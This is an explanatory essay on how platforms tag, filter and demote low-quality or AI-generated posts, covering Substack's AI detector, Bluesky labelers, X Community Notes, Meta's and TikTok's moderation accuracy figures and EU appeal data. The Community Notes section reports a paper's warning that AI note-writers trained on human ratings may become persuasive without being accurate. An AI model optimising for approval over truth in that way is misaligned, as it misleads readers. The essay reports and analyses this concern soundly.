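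An Associated Press guide in the Sentinel Colorado describes two filters that users set themselves. Pinterest has switches that reduce AI content in individual categories, including beauty, art, home decor and food. TikTok began testing a slider that turns AI content up or down, but even the lowest setting doesn't remove it all. Pinterest has since let parents influence how much AI content it recommends to their teenagers, according to *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See* (Abdullahi, 2026).

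YouTube has no comparable filter. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) suggests, among other things, paying for YouTube Premium, which removes all adverts, including AI-generated ones, and limiting time spent on short videos, but neither separates good videos from bad ones.

Bluesky gives users the most control. They can filter out AI content by subscribing to a third-party labelling service, according to Indicator's *Good news on the AI slop front*. The service attaches labels to posts or accounts, and each subscriber chooses whether a given label hides a post, covers it with a warning or has no effect. Two services can define "engagement bait" differently, and readers can pick the definition they prefer. This suits quality tags well because people disagree so much about which posts deserve them.

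Reader-set filters still need accurate labels. A volunteer who runs a popular labelling service on Bluesky may have no budget for audits and no staff to answer appeals. If most of an author's audience subscribes to that service, one wrong label can do as much damage as a demotion by Bluesky.

Readers also can't judge a filter if they never see what it hides. Email solves this with a spam folder. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* proposes a similar system that would detect likely abuse and quarantine it under the user's control. The same design would work for quality tags. A reader who checked the folder weekly and found three posts from friends would know to change the setting.

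A filter's default setting matters more than almost anything else about it, because few people change defaults. A filter that starts switched on is therefore a demotion with an opt-out. For example, the Shorenstein Center's *Reduce low-quality information in your social media feed* shows Facebook's setting for posts that fact-checkers have disputed already set to "Reduce", which readers can change to "Reduce more".

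A filter may also not work, or be too hard to find. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, June 2026) describes a test of 86 child safety features on the four platforms. More than half were broken, buried in menus or missing. The test didn't cover slop filters, but its results are a good reason to check that a control changes the feed before counting it as a remedy.

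### Substack's scan

Substack's AI detector works differently from both a label and a filter, because nothing happens until a reader asks. Since 21 July 2026, readers have been able to scan any new post, note or comment longer than 100 words. Pangram's detector then estimates how much of the text came from AI. Only the person who requested the scan sees the result, as The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* explains. ("Claudefishing" is Substack's word for passing off a chatbot's writing as a person's.)

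Authors can scan their own drafts, report a result they think is wrong, publish a "How I make this" statement about their use of AI, or disable the scan for a post. A spokesperson said the tools "do not impact discovery on the platform", according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*.

Many writers were furious, although this seems to be one of the mildest uses of a tag. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, said that a single false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Keeping the result private protects writers less than it seems to, because a reader can post a screenshot of it. If the detector misjudges an essay, every reader who scans it will probably get the same wrong answer, and they may take their agreement as confirmation.

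An author who opts out because the detector is unreliable looks the same to readers as one who has something to hide. Readers who try to scan an exempt post see the words "AI detection unavailable", which Late to the Future's *Substack's AI detector isn't broken* compares to a lawyer announcing that his client will plead the Fifth.

Other critics object to what the scan measures. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) quotes Monica Herbet, a Substack writer who uses AI but supplies the memories, arguments and final judgement herself: "The presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human." Substack concedes that the scan can't detect whether real care went into a piece, but argues that readers should know what they are getting. Some readers said they were on Substack precisely for human writing.

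Both sides have a point. The "How I make this" statement is probably the best part of the launch because it lets Herbet describe what she does in a way no percentage can, but a dishonest author can write one too.

### Notes written by AI and rated by people

In X's Community Notes, people rate AI-written notes before X shows them to readers. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X displays only the notes that people with differing views find helpful. In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets developers connect AI programs that write notes. These notes go through the same rating process, and only people can rate them.

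Counting votes alone would let the larger political side decide which notes appear. X's published method instead predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates all these numbers from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If one side rates a note helpful and the other rates it unhelpful, the last term accounts for most of the ratings, and the note's helpfulness stays low. A note normally needs a helpfulness of about 0.4 before X will show it, so it has to be rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

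*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for letting AI write the notes. Models can cover far more posts than volunteers can, and developers can train them on the ratings to improve their notes. The paper also warns that a model trained this way may become persuasive without being accurate, that volunteers may stop writing if AI notes crowd theirs out, and that raters may not be able to keep up with the number of notes.

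A platform could borrow this design for quality tags. A model would draft a note such as "This photo first appeared in 2019", and readers of differing views would decide whether to show it. A clumsy or unfair note should usually fail, so precision ought to be high. Recall would be low because most proposed notes never get enough support to appear. Those that do may arrive after most people have seen the post. These limits are tolerable for a viral hoax, but readers won't rate notes on thousands of posts that say "Agree?"

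Agreement across viewpoints doesn't guarantee truth, since people on both sides can share a mistake or a prejudice. For example, they might easily agree that an English learner's post "sounds like AI". Visible notes can also increase the moral outrage in replies, as described earlier.

### How authors adapt

Once a tag affects reach, people will change what they write. Some will stop posting bait, which is what the platform wants. Others will look for wording that gets the same reaction without the tag, or present their posts as something the rules exempt. Honest authors will adapt too, and a writer who has never used AI may start running drafts through an AI detector and removing good sentences that it flags.

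These responses are hard to tell apart from the number of flags. In the invented table at the start, the classifier flagged 60 of 1,000 posts, 40 correctly and 20 wrongly. Two things could happen after the platform begins demoting flagged posts:

| | Before | 20 authors stop baiting | 20 authors disguise their bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait posts | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 20 | 20 |
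| Wrong flags | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 67% | 40% |

Flags fall by a third in both cases, so the platform could report either one as a success. Only the number of missed posts differs, and the platform has to review a sample of unflagged posts to find out which case it is in. Precision also drops in both cases, so a tag that was accurate enough to justify demotion at launch may no longer be accurate enough a year later.

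Detectors of AI text are especially vulnerable to evasion. In response to Substack's launch, the developer Perry Metzger argued that any detector can be used to train an AI to evade it. The researcher Mor Naaman called detection a losing battle, because writers will run detectors on their own work too. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary use, since many people won't bother and developers can retrain detectors. But those people are mostly casual users, and someone who runs two hundred accounts for profit will make the effort. Over time, the tag may catch more casual users and fewer of the professionals it was meant for.

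### Whether to publish the rule

People who post need to know what a tag means to follow the rule behind it or to write a useful appeal. Publishing the definition also lets outsiders check whether the platform applies it consistently, but it helps spammers learn what to avoid.

Publishing a tagging rule works better when the rule describes what readers object to rather than only a sign of it. If the rule is "don't ask people to comment with a fixed word", an author can avoid the tag only by not asking, which is what the platform wants. Publishing a rule such as "don't use the phrases that AI overuses" does little except teach authors to replace those phrases, and their posts can remain just as empty. That is more a reason not to use such a rule than a reason to keep it secret.

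Keeping the whole rule secret also protects less than it appears to, because a spammer can publish a hundred versions of a post, see which ones spread, and work out roughly where the cutoff is. A teacher who posts twice a month can't do this, so secrecy puts honest authors at a greater disadvantage than spammers.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition, the exemptions, some borderline examples and the audited error rates, but withhold the exact threshold and the signals the classifier uses. When the platform flags a post, it should tell the author which part of the definition the post met and quote the relevant words. Some authors will use that information to evade the classifier with cleverer wording, but someone who wrote "Comment YES if you can help on Saturday" to find volunteers for a litter pick will learn how to ask without having the post's reach reduced.

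## What large platforms have reported

Most evidence from large platforms about wrong flags concerns posts they removed for breaking rules, such as those against spam, nudity or threats. LinkedIn's 94% figure for generic posts is one of the few published for a quality tag, and it is unclear what it measures.

Removal figures can't be converted into an error rate for engagement bait or slop. Quality categories are vaguer than most rules, which should produce more wrong flags, but low-quality posts also seem to be more common in the feed than posts that break the rules, which raises precision. We can't tell from the removal figures which effect is larger. We can learn from them how a large company measures its mistakes and how many remain after years of work on detailed written rules.

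### Meta's precision

In December 2025, Meta began publishing an overall precision figure, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. This percentage is much lower because it is a share of all content, not just removals.

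Both percentages describe the same mistakes. Suppose people publish 100,000 posts and Meta removes 1,000 of them, 100 wrongly. Those 100 posts are 10% of the removals and 0.1% of all posts. In general:

share of all posts wrongly removed = share of posts removed × (1 − precision)

Meta removed less than 1% of posts, so the share of all posts it removed by mistake would be small even if its removals were careless. If half of the removals were wrong, that share would still be less than 0.5%. Even a small share affects many people, because people publish hundreds of billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million.

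A quality tag with the same precision could wrongly flag many more posts, because it applies to more posts. If 5,000 of the 100,000 posts were engagement bait, a classifier with 80% recall and 90% precision would correctly flag 4,000 and wrongly flag about 440. That is more than four times the number of wrong removals in the example above, although a demotion usually harms an author less than a removal.

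At the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of removals that were wrong therefore seems to have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8% on Instagram and hardly changed on Facebook.

Better classifiers could explain Instagram's improvement, but a platform can also raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 800 of them correctly, and then raises its threshold until it removes only 260, 247 of them correctly. Its precision rises from 80% to 95%, but it catches 69% fewer violations.

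Meta reports that the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same, which suggests that it didn't start missing far more of them. But its prevalence figures also have problems.

### What an overall figure hides

Overall precision mostly reflects precision on the type of post a platform removes most often. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts each quarter for spam, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. The precision figures in this table are invented.

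| | Removals | Precision | Wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 million | 95% | 15 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| Both together | 308 million | 94% | 18.2 million |

Someone who applied the overall precision of 94% to violence and incitement would expect about 500,000 wrong removals in that category, but there were 3.2 million. To avoid this mistake, Meta measures precision separately for each kind of violation, calculates the wrong removals for each, and adds them up. A platform with several quality tags should do the same. A single precision figure for "low-quality posts" would mostly reflect the platform's most common tag, and it could rise or fall just because the amount of spam changed.

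Quarterly averages can also hide short spikes in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" in the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta doesn't give the length of that period or the kind of posts involved. If mistakes doubled for two days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 2%, too little to stand out in a quarterly average. Daily counts of flags would make such a bug much easier to spot.

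How reviewers label the samples can also change the results. In the same quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected the labels.

The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to its use of LLMs to close gaps in enforcement. But some of the fall could come from a change in measurement, because Meta announced in March that AI tools would also help to measure prevalence in its next reports. Running the old and new methods on the same sample would show how much.

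### The March 2026 tests

Meta was testing newer language models by 2025, and in one test that year they detected fake celebrity accounts better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers. In March 2026, it published several early results and announced that it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026).

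| Reported result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|
| The AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. | How many honest messages or pages it stopped, and how many scams it missed |
| User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. | Impersonators that users didn't notice, and any fan or parody accounts removed by mistake |
| The AI caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. | What the mistake rate is a share of |
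| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. | How many views honest advertisers lost |

The sexual solicitation test is the most informative because it covers both correct and wrong removals. Suppose the human team had correctly removed 100 posts and wrongly removed 25. If the AI correctly removed 200 and the share of removals that were wrong fell by 60%, it would have wrongly removed about 17. If instead the share of innocent posts that were removed fell by 60%, it would have wrongly removed 10, and either result would be a large improvement.

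But sexual solicitation is a fairly concrete offence, because someone offering sex for money usually has to mention both, even if in code. A generic post has no comparable wording that identifies it.

Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The tests on Arabic and Hindi described earlier show that a system can cover a language but barely distinguish harmful sentences from harmless ones in it.

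According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system with its most experienced reviewers before letting it make real decisions, and requires it to do consistently better than the current method. Each model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, and Meta keeps checking it after launch. These are sensible rules that anyone introducing a quality tag could adopt, but Meta doesn't publish the benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

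### How much of the review LLMs now do

By June 2026, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, attributes these figures to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same reporting, dates the 50% figure to 2025.

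The 50% is a share of the requests that people would otherwise have reviewed, not of all Meta's moderation decisions, because older classifiers also act on posts without human review. The LLMs are replacing people at the stage that tends to get the difficult posts.

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers, including those on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Such decisions are an easy source of millions of training examples, but they include the reviewers' mistakes, which a model may also learn.

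Some Meta employees objected that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. One insider said the models still removed harmless posts or quietly reduced their reach. Heise online also reported internal criticism that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this criticism. The Financial Times reported that automation should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason for automating and cites quality instead.

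### Reading "13% fewer mistakes"

In November 2026, Meta said its latest tests showed that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It had given the Financial Times the same two numbers in June. It is unclear whether the tests used Gemini, Muse Spark or both, and the change of model could easily have affected the results.

"Mistakes" could mean several things here. Suppose people review 10,000 reported posts, of which 4,000 break the rules. They remove 3,000 of these, miss 1,000 and also remove 500 harmless posts. An LLM that finds 10% more violations removes 3,300 and misses 700. The table shows how many harmless posts it would remove under each reading of the 13%. All the numbers are invented except the two percentages.

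| What falls by 13% | Harmless posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| (Human reviewers, for comparison) | 500 | 85.7% |
| The number of harmless posts removed | 435 | 88.4% |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 468 | 87.6% |
| All mistakes, including missed violations | 605 | 84.5% |

In the last row, the LLM makes fewer mistakes overall than people do but removes about a fifth more harmless posts. Meta's full statement refers to mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests that it means wrong removals, but the wording doesn't rule out the case in the last row.

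Even on the most favourable reading, a 13% reduction is modest. If nine removals in 100 had been wrong, about eight still would be.

Checking the claim would require knowing which posts Meta used, who decided the correct answers, and whether the human reviewers were trained specialists or hurried contractors. It would also require separate results for each category and language, because a 13% average improvement could include a large improvement for spam and a decline for satire.

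### What Meta's employees described

Employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account that month, summarised in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that people had more trouble than before getting such mistakes corrected, and that some moderation teams had halved in size. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them.

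Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms, called claims of politically motivated enforcement baseless, and cited the 13% and 10% figures. It added that people can appeal.

The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of cases wrong in every language, while an LLM gets 7.5% wrong in the languages that make up 80% of cases and 13.5% wrong in the rest. The LLM's overall error rate would be 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers'. But people who write in the less common languages would face 35% more mistakes, and an employee who handles complaints in those languages would see the system getting worse.

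This may not be what happened. The employees didn't give an error rate, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a system may notice its failures more than its successes. But they can also see failures that an average hides. Results for each language would be the best way to settle the matter.

bdnews24.com (2026) reports in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. That is about six times as many per month, but the count is limited evidence because it depends on which cases the group hears about, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

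### Mistakes during elections

The best-documented recent mistakes involve politicians and campaigners, who have lawyers and press officers to pursue complaints. In October 2026, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts. It also objected to an automatic translation that changed a comment's description of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, from "future prisoner" to "future president". Meta blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which made that explanation less convincing, but Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment as well.

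On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes on a day of demonstrations. A Meta spokesman first blamed an abnormal amount of activity, such as posts and comments. A day later he said security systems had detected a tool, based on Anthropic's model Claude, that was reading profiles and posts.

Wallace presents these cases as evidence of what can go wrong when automation replaces people. They show that automated mistakes can happen at a very bad time, but not that an LLM misread a post. The No Kings suspension seems to have been a reaction to the account's activity, and a translation error isn't a moderation decision.

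Meta's changing explanation for the suspension is more relevant to quality tags. If Meta needed a day to work out why it had suspended a famous account, an ordinary author is unlikely to learn why one post was shown to fewer people. It would help if the platform stored the rule and the relevant words with each tag when applying it.

Meta's filing to the Brazilian court listed human review within two hours for any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Few people whose motivational posts are wrongly tagged can expect human review that quickly.

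### Accuracy figures under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people contest moderation decisions and to publish regular reports on their moderation. The standard reports have a section on automated moderation that gives accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language, according to Maynard's guide to the data. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses what the largest platforms reported about complaints for the second half of 2025.

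TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in those six months, and its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for the automated decisions, which Global Dating Insights describes as the share that later checks confirmed.

If both percentages apply to the 112 million removals, TikTok's systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million posts in half a year. That error rate is lower than Meta's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Meta's covers decisions by people and machines worldwide, while TikTok's covers only automated decisions in the EU. A platform that automates the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to people should have higher precision on its automated decisions. Measured precision also depends on whether the later checks covered a random sample or only decisions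 that someone had questioned.

TikTok's complaint figures suggest caution about the 97.6% precision figure. According to Maynard's data, TikTok fully or partly reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times. That is nearly three times the 2.5 million wrong removals that 97.6% precision implies. The figures aren't necessarily inconsistent, because users can also complain about account suspensions, reduced reach and decisions made by people.

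In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, also reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Hutchinson (2026) notes the same large reduction in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*. The number had risen by 64 since the previous report, so most of the cut came earlier.

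The accuracy tables by language may be the most useful part of these reports. Outsiders could use them to compare a company's automated moderation in, say, English and Bulgarian, and test complaints like those of Meta's employees. Maynard also lists recall as a required measure, and Meta's global precision figure doesn't cover it.

### Why successful appeals don't measure accuracy

Across the largest platforms that disclosed outcomes, 39.1% of complaints decided in the second half of 2025 led to a full or partial reversal. Maynard calls this the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". But it covers only decisions that people contested, which differ from the rest.

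In this invented example, two platforms each flag a million posts and get 200,000 wrong, so both have a precision of 80%. On each platform, 10,000 wrongly flagged authors complain and 8,000 of them win.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from wrongly flagged authors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints from correctly flagged authors | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Flags reversed | 8,000 | 8,000 |
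| Share of complaints that succeed | 40% | 8% |
| Share of all flags reversed | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Platform B looks five times as accurate as Platform A because more of its correctly flagged authors complain. Both companies could also report that more than 99% of their flags were never reversed, even though one in five was wrong.

The share of complaints that led platforms to reverse a moderation decision varies widely. It was 9.6% at YouTube, 11.8% at Snapchat, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. YouTube may have made better decisions, received more unfounded complaints, or been less willing to reverse its decisions. It imposed 1.5 million suspensions on users for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded complaints", which suggests it received many of them, though YouTube itself decided which ones those were. SHEIN's rate covers only decisions that users complained about, so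 it does not mean that more than nine in ten of all its moderation decisions were wrong.

A low success rate for appeals is especially poor evidence that quality tags are accurate, because users may not know that a post was demoted or may not bother to contest a single demotion. If the model that assigned the tag also handles the appeal, it may repeat its mistake. Meta says that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it doesn't make the same promise for individual posts.

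The EU law lets people take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. These bodies provide a check on the platforms' own reviews, but they see very few cases. In the second half of 2025, they decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. In the first half of that year, according to the European Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The two figures cover different platforms, but a change in which disputes reached a decision is a more likely explanation for the gap than moderation becoming so much worse in six months.

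Some of these cases concern posts that platforms left up, which is useful because complaints by a post's author reveal only wrong removals. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). The sample contains a lot of serious cases, because people had reported the posts and then cared enough to challenge the platform's answer, so the result doesn't mean that platforms miss 70% of all hate speech.

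The law could eventually produce evidence about quality tags as well. The Commission says the right to contest decisions extends to "shadow bans", in which a platform reduces a post's reach without deleting it. A demotion for engagement bait seems to qualify. However, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) does not include demoted posts in its list of the disputes the centre accepted between April 2025 and March 2026, which covers removed posts, pages and groups, suspended accounts, and potentially violating content left up.

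### Grok's scores on X

X's use of Grok is closer to quality tagging than the removals Meta and TikTok report. But people who examined X's published code did not find definitions of the 2025 quality and slop annotations or the instructions used to produce the 2026 scores. The code also doesn't show how much the annotations and scores affect what people see.

Outsiders can't calculate Grok's error rate from the code alone. They would need the scores Grok gave to a random sample of real posts and the definition it was supposed to apply. Without the definition, they could measure only how often Grok's scores matched their own judgments, and a disagreement about a motivational post wouldn't prove that either was wrong.

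In 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation of Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science. The Commission may be able to find out more about X's quality tags. The most useful evidence would be X's own tests of the low-quality flag, broken down by language, and a record of how far flagged posts fall in the feed.
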